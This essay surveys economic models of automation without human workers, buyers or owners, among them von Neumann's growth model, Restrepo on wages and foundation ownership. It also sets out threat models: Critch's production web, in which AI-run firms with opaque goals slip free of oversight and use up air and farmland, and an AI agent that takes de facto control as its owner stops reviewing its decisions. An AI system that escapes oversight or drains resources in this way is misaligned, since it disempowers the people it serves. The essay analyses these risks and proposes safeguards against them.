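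People do well at first. Workers retire on generous terms, and goods are so cheap that nobody can persuade a court that the companies are doing harm. By the time people realise that the companies' goals differ from their own, they depend on the web for basic needs and cannot stop it. The web then uses up the farmland, the drinking water and finally the oxygen, which its machines do not need.

Critch told the story three times, changing which jobs go first and whether the banks keep up. All three versions end the same way because the same pressure to produce drives them. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, which keeps going if one person wanders off, no matter who is in front. Closing or fixing one company might therefore achieve little unless the competitive pressure also eased.

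But the companies' shareholders need oxygen, so an AI manager that did what they wanted would warn them about the air and pay to protect it. The story partly avoids this objection by assuming that the companies' real goals are opaque and came from training for productivity. But shareholders could lose control even of obedient managers. A company whose board reviews its AI's decisions once a year will close deals sooner than one whose board reviews them every week. Each board then cuts back its reviews, although all the boards would prefer that everyone kept reviewing. A law or an agreement could prevent this, so the story requires people to keep failing to agree even as the danger becomes obvious.

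### Do firms need customers?

A common objection is that firms cannot profit if nobody can afford their products. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how firms could reach that point even though they foresee it.

Suppose ten identical firms each employ one worker for 50,000 a year, and each worker spends 40,000, divided equally among the ten firms. An AI system can do each job for 20,000. A firm that replaces its worker saves 30,000 and loses 4,000 of its own sales, while the other nine lose 36,000 between them. So every firm replaces its worker, and each saves 30,000 but loses 40,000 in sales. A firm that kept its worker would be even worse off. *The AI Layoff Trap* describes the extreme case as "boundless productivity and zero demand".

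This result holds only if nobody else spends the money. Each firm in the example pays 20,000 to an AI supplier, which may spend it on chips and electricity. The firms may also put their savings into more machines. Firms need sales, but a sale to another firm brings in as much money as a sale to a person.

### Von Neumann's growth model

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how far sales between firms can carry an economy. He first presented his paper in 1932, and it appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). His model has a list of goods and a list of processes, each of which turns fixed quantities of some goods into fixed quantities of others in one year. A machine counts as an input at the start of the year and as an output at the end. Here is an economy with two goods:

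| Process | Goods at the start of the year | Goods at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Making robots | 1 robot and 2 batteries | 2 robots |
| Making batteries | 1 robot | 1 robot and 3 batteries |

In a loop that starts with 100 robots and 100 batteries, half the robots build robots and the other half make batteries. In the first year, the 50 robots that build robots use up all 100 batteries and make 50 more robots, while the other 50 make 150 batteries. The next year begins with 150 of each, so the loop has grown by 50 per cent without any human buying anything. After ten years there are about 5,770 of each. The robots would run short of batteries if more than half of them built robots, and unused batteries would pile up if fewer did.

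The firms also make a profit. If a robot costs 6 and a battery costs 1, a robot maker starts with a robot and two batteries, worth 8, and ends with two robots, worth 12. A battery maker starts with a robot, worth 6, and ends with a robot and three batteries, worth 9. Both earn a profit of 50 per cent. At the end of the first year, the battery firm sells its 150 batteries to the robot firm for 150 and buys 25 robots from it for 150. These payments are equal, so neither firm needs an outside customer to bring in money.

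Von Neumann proved a general version for any number of goods and processes. If process i runs at scale xᵢ, and at a scale of 1 uses aᵢⱼ of good j and makes bᵢⱼ of it, the economy can grow by a factor α only if, for every good j,

Σᵢ bᵢⱼxᵢ ≥ α Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ

This year's output of each good must cover next year's larger needs, and no process can earn more than the going rate of interest. Von Neumann showed that some combination of production scales and prices always meets both conditions, and that the growth rate then equals the interest rate. The two rates are equal because owners reinvest everything they earn. If machines wore out faster than they could replace themselves, the same equations would describe a shrinking loop.

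Von Neumann's economy did have human workers, but he treated their food as an input, like the batteries here. All income beyond these "necessities of life" went back into production.

Richard Goodwin dismissed the paper as unrealistic in the late 1930s, and later called this the greatest intellectual mistake of his career, according to HET Website's *Von Neumann System*. Tjalling Koopmans thought the paper's influence showed that an important contribution could come from "not very good economics". Zalai (2004), in *The von Neumann Model and the Early Models of General Equilibrium*, rejects solutions in which people's consumption is worth nothing as "mathematical artefacts" that no economy could sustain. That objection is reasonable if production needs human workers, who have to eat, but it does not rule out a production loop whose workers are machines.

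### When people take part of the output

Now suppose that at the end of each year, people take a fixed share of the robots and batteries to clean their homes and power their cars.

| Share people take | Yearly growth of the loop | What people get in year 1 | What people get in year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 35% | 15 of each | 223 of each |
| 20% | 20% | 30 of each | 155 of each |
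| One third | 0% | 50 of each | 50 of each |
| 40% | −10% | 60 of each | 23 of each |

Taking more now slows growth, and Zalai expects this trade-off in any sensible version of the model. By the fourth year, people who take 20 per cent are getting more than people who take a third, so human owners often want their firms to reinvest. An economy that sells little to people today may be investing to sell them more later, and outsiders can't easily tell it from one that never will.

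Patience is riskier when loops compete. Suppose one loop gives people 20 per cent, a rival gives them nothing, and both start with 100 robots. After ten years the first has about 620 robots and the rival about 5,770. People receive more every year, but their loop is a shrinking part of the economy. If they took a fixed 30 robots and 30 batteries a year instead, their loop would fall behind at first, then keep pace at about 40 per cent of the rival's size. As long as there is room to grow, competition alone need not eliminate a loop that supports a fixed number of people.

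A real economy would have to reach this point while it still had workers, whose savings help to pay for new machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that automation can reduce wages and therefore the savings that fund it. They define "automation breakaway" as the point at which savings from the income of machines and AI can pay for maintenance and further automation. Suppose these expenses come to 250 a year in an economy that produces 1,000. If the owners of the machines and AI receive 400 and save half, their 200 is not enough. If more automation cuts output to 980 but raises the owners' income to 560, they save 280 and no longer need the workers' savings. An economy can therefore move closer to breakaway even as its output falls. The owners in this example are still human buyers, since they spend the other half of their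 income.

### Who would want the loop to continue?

Von Neumann's equations leave out the decision to reinvest. A human shareholder usually reinvests to spend more later. A share that will never pay anything is worth only what the next investor will pay for it, so its price should collapse once investors understand this. The robots could still keep working, but a human who owned them would have good reason to sell them or put them to useful work.

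A permanent loop therefore needs an owner who never wants to spend, or no owner at all. Bayern's memberless LLC has no owners to pay, and its founder could tell the program to grow forever. Alexander considered the milder case of a rich donor who creates an automated charity to support mathematical research. He thought such entities would matter only in proportion to their share of the money. The two loops suggest that this share might not stay small, because an owner that spends nothing outgrows owners that spend.

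Money is a claim on other people's goods, so it is useful only to a holder who wants something. In *When AIs become consumers*, Rushkoff (2025) describes a vision he attributes to technology billionaires, in which AIs earn digital currency as contractors and spend it on energy, memory and processing power. The companies selling these resources would not care whether their customers were human.

In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (2018), the economist Anton Korinek treats both humans and machines as entities that absorb resources to maintain or multiply themselves, and that supply work. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in UVA Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*. Ordinary accounts would treat a robot's battery as a cost of production, while Korinek's approach treats it more like the robot's consumption. Under either description,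 the robot uses resources and supplies work. AIs can therefore be buyers, because what matters to a seller is that they can pay. Whether their purchases benefit anyone depends on whether the AIs have interests, and Korinek notes that a machine does not need consciousness to absorb resources.

In a later lecture, *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek said that an economy does not need human demand. He added that he did not think people wanted an economy "of the machines, by the machines, and for the machines".

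An economy without human buyers might be harder to reach than to sustain. Robots will not buy Ruth's bread, so bakeries and clothes shops would fail as their customers lost their wages, and these businesses would stop ordering robots. A slump like the one in *The AI Layoff Trap* could halt automation before firms that served only machines had grown large enough to replace the lost sales. Von Neumann's model cannot show whether this would happen, because it describes a loop already in balance.

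### Land, energy and the law

Von Neumann assumed that labour and natural resources could expand without limit. At 50 per cent growth a year, 100 robots would become about 64 billion in fifty years, but they would eventually run short of metal, land or energy. Scarcity would slow the loop, but it could also make the loop more dangerous to people, who need some of the same resources.

Korinek considers this scarcity the main threat. Suppose a hectare earns 1,000 a year from wheat and 5,000 from solar panels that power robots. Landowners will switch to panels until wheat becomes about five times as profitable. People with shares in the robots can pay the higher price for bread, but people with nothing to sell may go hungry, even though no machine is trying to harm them. Korinek's remedies include a guaranteed subsistence income, property that only humans may hold, and steering technology in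 a different direction.

Rushkoff is more hopeful. He thinks that once big business no longer needs people, they could manage food and housing as shared resources and work for one another. They would need to keep enough land and energy to do this, and he expects the AI economy to compete with them for energy.

A government could still tax the loop, reserve land for people or send the police. Alexander worried that a state might have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop a ride-hailing program that paid anyone who supplied it with computing power. Mines and factories are easier to find, but a government may not want to close them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which retells the production web story, imagines countries offering tax breaks to automated companies because they bring in revenue without needing schools or hospitals. If one country regulates them strictly, they move to another.

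### Machines that make too many machines

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the economists Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes describe an economy that stops serving people even though people own everything in it and want more goods. Machines in this economy produce both consumer goods and new machines. Each machine's software divides the machine's output between the two, and new machines inherit that software. In the efficient state, each machine makes one replacement for itself and puts the rest of its output into consumer goods.

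An error in the code then makes a few machines build slightly too many machines. If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for the faulty machines, firms use fewer of them, and they die out. If buyers can judge a machine's performance only imperfectly, small errors spread. Suppose an error of size e makes machines multiply faster by e, while lower prices slow them by 50e². Lower prices slow machines with an error of 0.1 by 0.5, so the error disappears, but they slow machines with an error of 0.01 by only 0.005, so that error spreads. Better monitoring would raise the 50, but a small enough error would still spread.

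Ely and Szentes prove that, unless buyers can read the software perfectly, the only stable outcome is one in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing. The proof does not show how long this would take, and nobody in the model compares new machines with old ones. As small errors added up to large ones, owners who saw the shops emptying could return to earlier software if they had kept a copy. Even so, the model shows that human ownership and demand may not be enough to keep an economy serving people.

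| | Who owns | Who decides | Who works | Who buys | Who answers when something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascended economy | Automated funds, perhaps with humans behind them | Algorithms | Robots | Other firms | Unclear |
| Production web | Shareholders | AI managers; boards in name | Robots and software | People at first, then other firms | Nobody a court can hold liable |
| Robot and battery loop | Anyone or nobody | Whoever sets the rule to reinvest | Robots | The other firm | Not in the model |
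| Ely and Szentes' economy | People | Firms, and the software in the machines | Machines | People at first, then only firms | Not in the model |

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose most of their influence without a closed loop and without any AI seizing power. It argues that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Firms pay people because they need their work, and other firms make what those people want to buy. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output, and about 60 per cent of output is paid to labour. People also steer the economy deliberately, for example through strikes and boycotts, but these work only if the employer needs the strikers and the boycotters have money to spend.

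States also need people. A government that relies on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Governments with large oil revenues depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A government that taxed AI companies and used machines as police could ignore its citizens even more easily. Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to culture. Harmful ideologies have needed living believers, which limited the damage they could do, but AI systems could sustain them without human believers.

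Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich, perhaps richer than today, while AIs direct a growing share of the economy. This resembles the loop that paid people 20 per cent and fell behind its rival. In absolute disempowerment, people cannot afford land, energy or food. Scarcity could turn relative disempowerment into absolute disempowerment.

Institutions might not be able to correct one another. A state could tax AI profits and give everyone an income to replace lost wages, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depends on them. Companies could also spend their growing profits on lobbying against the tax.

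Korinek's account of economic history supports the claim that being needed protects people. When land was the scarce resource, most people lived close to subsistence. After the Industrial Revolution, labour became scarce, and living standards in rich countries rose about twentyfold. But being needed is not the only protection. States pay pensions to citizens who will never work or fight again, and Norway, already a democracy when it found oil, remained one. These cases suggest that institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. They don't show that institutions would survive if almost nobody were needed, since even pensioners live among workers whom the state still needs.

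*Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticises the mechanisms behind gradual scenarios, including this one and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Both assume that AI progress continues without interruption while people slowly lose influence. That assumption is open to question, because people losing their jobs would probably react while their votes and strikes still counted, and a crisis could interrupt AI development. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance, but think that competition between firms and between states would wear it down. They do not estimate whether resistance or competition would be stronger.

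*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns this scenario into a flowchart that leads from widespread use of AI, through lost jobs, to people who cannot afford to survive. Much of the protection comes late in the sequence, when people would have the least power to demand it, and consists of managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

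Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a plausible plan to stop gradual disempowerment, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough. They suggest limiting AI's influence, strengthening human control, and measuring the problem. Statisticians could record AI's share of national output separately from labour and capital, how many major corporate decisions AIs make, and how much AIs spend without supervision. Records of who approved the spending might show whether a fast-growing economy was investing for people or had stopped serving them, which total output would not show.

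## Does capital need human workers or human owners?

The robot and battery firms in von Neumann's model made a profit of 50 per cent a year without employing anyone. Under Karl Marx's theory, which most economists reject, this is impossible because all profit comes from human labour. If the theory is right, companies that automated everything would destroy their own profits. In most economists' models of full automation, profits continue, but nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines, and the models usually assume that those owners are people.

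### Marx on machines

Marx, in *Capital Volume One*, contrasts two ways of trading. A farmer who sells corn to buy clothes can stop once he has the clothes. A merchant who spends £100 on cotton and sells it for £110 has just as much reason to do the same with the £110. Marx writes the merchant's circuit as M–C–M′, for money, commodity and more money. The circuit has no natural end because it starts and finishes with money. Marx calls the capitalist "capital personified", somebody who has adopted the circuit's aim as their own.

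In the English translation, value in this circuit takes on an "automatically active character". The German phrase means "automatic subject", which Bensch, in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“*, reads as an allusion to Hegel, not a metaphor or a joke. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, notes that recent critics widely accept the comparison between capital and a subject. This comparison anticipates Stross's slow AI because it makes the individual capitalist look replaceable.

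Marx argues that the extra £10 in the circuit comes from labour. In his example, a machine worth £1,000 that wears out in 1,000 days passes £1 of value to each day's product. The machine can never pass on more value than it cost, but a worker can add more value in a day than the day's wage.

Suppose Ruth's baker adds 80 of value a day and earns 50. A robot that could replace the baker costs 40,000 and lasts 1,000 days.

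| Per day | With the baker | With the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Flour and wear on the oven | 70 | 70 |
| Wages | 50 | 0 |
| Wear on the robot | 0 | 40 |
| Total cost | 120 | 110 |
| Value of the bread, on Marx's theory | 150 | 110 |
| Surplus | 30 | 0 |

Ruth has a reason to buy the robot anyway. While her rivals still employ bakers, bread sells for 150 and she makes a profit of 40 a day instead of 30. Once they all copy her, the price falls to 110 and nobody makes a profit. Morris-Suzuki's *Robots and Capitalism* quotes the Marxist economist Ernest Mandel, who concluded that capitalism is incompatible with fully automated production across industry and agriculture.

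Some Marxists have tried to explain how profit could survive automation. Morris-Suzuki argued in 1984 that manufacturing could be fully automatic as long as people still wrote the software. *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, a post in the economist Branko Milanovic's newsletter, relies on jobs in which people prefer a human, such as nursing or ice-skating. Suppose the automated industries have 900 of capital, all in machines, and so produce no surplus on Marx's theory. The human services have 20 in machines and 80 in wages, and produce a surplus of 80. Investors move their money until both earn the same rate, which is 8 per cent (80 on a total of 1,000). The automated industries then receive 72 of the 80 that the human services produced.

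This preserves profit only while the human sector survives. One reader of the newsletter doubted that people who grow up with AI performers will care as much about human ones.

### Could a machine count as a worker?

Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, in *Inhuman Power* (2019), challenge Marx's assumption that only people can labour. Marx ranked the worst architect above the best bee because the architect imagines the building before building it. According to Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, *Inhuman Power* uses research on animals and machine learning against this kind of reasoning. For example, it treats AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as evidence that creativity is not only human.

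They accept that much supposed automation depends on badly paid people who clean data and correct the machines' mistakes. But they think other left-wing critics make too much of this, since those people may be training their own replacements.

If a general AI can learn any job, it resembles the baker more than the oven. Ruth's robot costs 40 a day. If it adds 80, as the baker did, the bread is worth 150 again and the surplus is 40. The robot therefore produces a larger surplus than the baker did if we count it as a labourer, and none if we don't. If it does count, capitalism could continue without people, whom *Inhuman Power* imagines as "outdated hardware".

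Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, defends the older view that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit. Cockshott and Renaud (2016), in *Humans robots values*, question the distinction between human and non-human work, but note that animals can do only some kinds of work. A horse can pull a van but can't learn to bake. This difference in versatility supports Wright's view less as machines become able to do more kinds of work.

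The baker and the robot also differ in legal status. The baker sells labour by the day and can resign, whereas Ruth owns the robot outright, as a Roman master owned Stichus. An AI that could hold property and hire itself out, as Salib and Goldstein propose, would be closer to Marx's wage worker.

### Profit without labour

*Robots and Capitalism*, Ian Steedman's 1985 reply to Morris-Suzuki, makes this question less important. Steedman argued that a fully automated economy would have no surplus value in Marx's sense, yet its private owners could all earn the same positive rate of profit. He took this as evidence of the limits of Marx's theory, not of capitalism.

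The table shows that if bread falls to 110, the robot earns back only its 40,000 cost over 1,000 days. Few people would tie up 40,000 for nearly three years for no return, especially if the robot could earn something by building other robots. Bakeries would buy fewer robots and bake less, so bread would stay above 110. At 120, a robot would bring in 50,000 over its life. Its owner earns a return because robots are scarce compared with their profitable uses, whether or not anyone works alongside them. Profit would disappear only if robots became so plentiful that another one would earn no more than it cost in any use.

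The Marxist philosopher Chris Arthur accepted Steedman's numbers but argued in *Re*, a message to an email list (Arthur 1998), that the owners would receive "quasi rents", which are payments for something in limited supply, rather than profit. The distinction matters little here, because an investor will buy a robot to earn rent as readily as to earn profit. Marx's description of the circuit holds even if Arthur is right, since it doesn't depend on where the extra money comes from.

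### What would happen to wages

Capital and labour have so far needed each other. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, give the example of hammers, which lose value when there are too few workers to use them, but make each worker's labour more valuable as they become more plentiful. Machines that need no workers would end this mutual dependence.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the change as a race. Automation takes tasks away from people, while saving pays for machines that make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Let a be the yearly rate at which automation shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do, and G the fastest rate at which saving can keep capital growing. The number σ, which is less than 1 here, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. In the long run, wages grow at these rates:

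- a / (1 − σ), if a is at most G(1 − σ)
- (G − a) / σ, if a is higher than that but no more than G
- zero, if a is more than G

With G at 6 per cent and σ at 0.5, the results are:

| Speed of automation (a) | Growth of output | Growth of wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4% | Settles above zero |
| 4% | 6% | 4% | Tends to zero |
| 5% | 6% | 2% | Tends to zero |
| 7% | 6% | 0% | Tends to zero |

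Faster automation raises wages at first and then holds them back. Korinek and Suh write that labour receives all the income in the middle range, but this looks like a slip, because wages that grow at 4 per cent can't keep up with output that grows at 6. The formulas also depend on people always having some harder task to move to, and wages collapse if machines can eventually do every task.

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) starts from that end point. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, makes two main assumptions: that computers can eventually do every kind of work, with robots where necessary, for a finite amount of computing power, and that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, in which everyone earns what they add to output.

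He calls work "bottleneck" if the economy cannot keep growing without it, and "supplementary" if it can. Energy and food production are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and live music may be supplementary. Computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work because the computing power is worth more elsewhere.

A worker then earns at most what the computing power needed to replace them could earn in another use. If Q is the economy's computing power and H is the amount that would replace every worker,

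labour's share of income ≤ H / (Q + H)

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, two units of computing power can replace each of them, and a unit earns 15,000 a year. Replacing all the workers would take 200 units (H), and each worker earns at most 30,000. With 200 units of computing power, output is 6 million and wages are at most half of it. With 19,800 units, output is 300 million. Wages still total at most 3 million, so their share falls to at most 1 per cent, even though nobody's pay has fallen, because the added output comes from computing power.

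Restrepo's figures suggest how far the real economy is from this. He cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers combined. If replacing a worker took as much computing power as a brain, the upper limit on labour's share would fall below 1 per cent after another 23 to 30 doublings of computing power. It could happen much sooner if software can do the same work with less computing power than a brain.

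Restrepo also argues that total wages would not fall below their level before AI. Workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so a competitive market must pay them at least as much in total. But the zone would need land and energy, and total wages could fall if the AI economy made these more expensive, as in Korinek's example of wheat and solar panels. The argument also covers only total wages, so individual workers could still earn less. If software suddenly became able to do a baker's last remaining task, the baker's pay could drop at once, even while other people's pay rose.

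In *Discussion*, an invited response, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praise Restrepo for drawing striking predictions from such a general model. His first assumption is open to question. He expects that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a human touch, so that few people would insist on a human therapist if a superhuman one were available. That may be true of therapy, but if Milanovic is right that audiences want a human ice-skater because she is human, no amount of computing power can replace her. Her pay could then rise with her audience's income, and labour's share would stay above zero as long as people kept spending part of their income on work like hers.

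### Who would own the machines?

In a world without work, people could still live on what they owned. If the 100 workers in the last example owned the computing power equally, each would receive 2.97 million a year on top of any wages. If one of them owned all of it, the other 99 would have only their 30,000 in wages. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income, or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing the income from it.

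Trammell and Patel expect ownership to become far more unequal. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate over generations because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, when adding capital without adding workers brought lower and lower returns, but right about a future in which capital needs no workers.

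Suppose capital earns 10 per cent a year. One family has 10 million and saves 80 per cent of its income, so its fortune grows by 8 per cent a year. Another has 1 million and saves 20 per cent, so its fortune grows by 2 per cent a year. After 50 years the first family has about 469 million and the second about 2.7 million. The first family is then about 174 times as rich as the second, up from 10 times at the start.

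In the Forethought interview *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell discusses why poor countries might stop catching up with rich ones. Cheap labour has helped poor countries attract investment, but it would attract less if machines were cheaper.

*Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026) examines their claim that a global progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme". In our example, a yearly 6 per cent tax on the richer family's wealth would slow its growth to 2 per cent, if the family did not spend less or move its money abroad. Albrecht wants to separate several questions that the debate treats as one, including how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax.

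Depreciation would slow the growth of fortunes. A computer that earns 30 a year for every 100 invested but loses 25 in value leaves its owner only 5 to spend or save, so fortunes would grow much more slowly than capital's share of total income suggests. Economists often warn that workers end up paying part of a tax on capital, because the tax leaves them with fewer machines and makes them less productive. That warning would apply much less in the long run Restrepo describes, where a worker's pay no longer depends on how much computing power there is.

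Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that arguments about AI and the economy often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them absurd. One that should be stated is that people who own machines on paper will still be able to control them and collect the income they produce.

### Firms that nobody owns

Piketty's theory allows for prodigal sons, who spend what their parents saved. A fund without heirs doesn't have this problem, and such funds already control some very large companies. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28 per cent of the shares in the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk and about 77 per cent of the votes. Foundations also control the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk.

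A Danish foundation of this kind has no shareholders or members. The founder gives up the property permanently, as with a waqf, and the foundation spends the dividends it receives on purposes in its charter, such as medical research, or reinvests them. Unlike Bayern's memberless companies, it must have human officeholders, because Danish law requires a board of at least three people. A public authority can remove board members who neglect their duties. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's board, which consists of academics.

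These boards act like controlling shareholders. In 2025 Novo Nordisk was losing ground to a rival in weight-loss drugs, and its foundation wanted to change the company's directors faster than the directors were willing to accept. In October the chairman and six other directors announced that they would leave. The foundation used its votes to replace them in November, and its own chairman, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became the company's chairman.

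*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies replaced their managers less often than other companies and survived longer. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, 2021) found that such companies performed better when the foundation's board was more independent of the company's managers. Neither result proves that foundation ownership causes success, since founders may have been more likely to give strong companies to foundations. But a large firm can prosper for generations even when no person is entitled to most of its profits.

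A charitable foundation owns about 94 per cent of the shares in Bosch, the German engineering company. These shares entitle it to income but carry no votes. A separate trust has 93 per cent of the votes and almost no shares, so the people who run it control the company with no prospect of owning its wealth.

| | Who owns | Who decides | Who works | Who buys | Who answers when something goes wrong |
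|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrepo's economy | Whoever owns the computing power | Not in the model | Computers; people in some jobs | Not in the model | Not in the model |
| Novo Nordisk | A foundation that nobody owns, and other shareholders | Managers and directors; the foundation's board can replace the directors | Employees | Patients, insurers and health services | The company; its directors and the foundation's board for misconduct |
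| A firm whose owner always accepts an AI's advice | A person | The AI, in practice | People or machines | Anyone | The company, and perhaps the people who approved the advice |

### How AI systems could come to hold wealth

The most direct route to capital without human owners is a law that lets AI systems own property. Idaho and Utah have ruled this out, and Delaware's draft would not allow it. Korinek's idea of property that only humans may hold would reserve part of the economy for human owners even if other states allowed AI ownership.

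If AI systems could keep what they earned, they might come to own much of the economy's capital by saving more than people do. Suppose they own 1 per cent of all capital and reinvest everything, while people spend 40 per cent of their income from capital. If capital earns 5 per cent a year, AI systems would own half of it after about 240 years. If it earns 20 per cent, as it might in a fast-growing automated economy, this would take only about 67 years. A rule that made AI systems pay out 40 per cent of their income to people would keep their share at 1 per cent.

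Legislatures have restricted this kind of saving before. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune, around £600,000, to gather interest until all his sons and grandsons then living had died. At 5 per cent it would have grown about eighteenfold by 1856, when the last of them died. Parliament was alarmed and passed a law in 1800 that limited how long later wills could do the same. Thellusson's fund grew very little because legal fees and poor management consumed the gains, but an AI-run fund might avoid both.

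American tax law generally makes private foundations pay out about 5 per cent of their investments each year. It also stops them from holding more than about a fifth of a company's votes, so a foundation like Novo Nordisk's would be hard to set up there. But England removed its limit on accumulation for most new private trusts in 2009, and some American states let trusts last forever.

An AI could also control wealth that it doesn't own, as company managers have long done. *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, 1932) classified 88 of the 200 largest American companies as under management control, because no shareholder had a large enough stake to challenge the managers.

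Suppose Ruth owns a hundred small firms, and an AI agent that manages them sends her 1,000 decisions a month to approve. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 83 hours. The advice is usually good, so she starts approving everything without reading it, including a recommendation to reinvest all the profits. She could still dismiss the agent, but everything she knows about the firms comes from it, and none of her staff remember how to run them. A ban on AI ownership would not change this, because the agent can manage the firms without owning anything.

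Compulsory dividends would help more, because the agent can't reinvest money that Ruth has already received. She could also hire an auditor who checks the firms' bank accounts and warehouses without relying on the agent's records, or give the agent authority that expires unless she renews it. All of this takes money and time, and the pressure that led the boards in Critch's story to review less would apply to her too.

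She would also need someone who could take over. When Novo Nordisk's foundation overruled the company's directors, the foundation's chairman had already run the company for 16 years. If a foundation had let an AI run its company for a generation, it might have the same voting power but nobody who knew how to use it.
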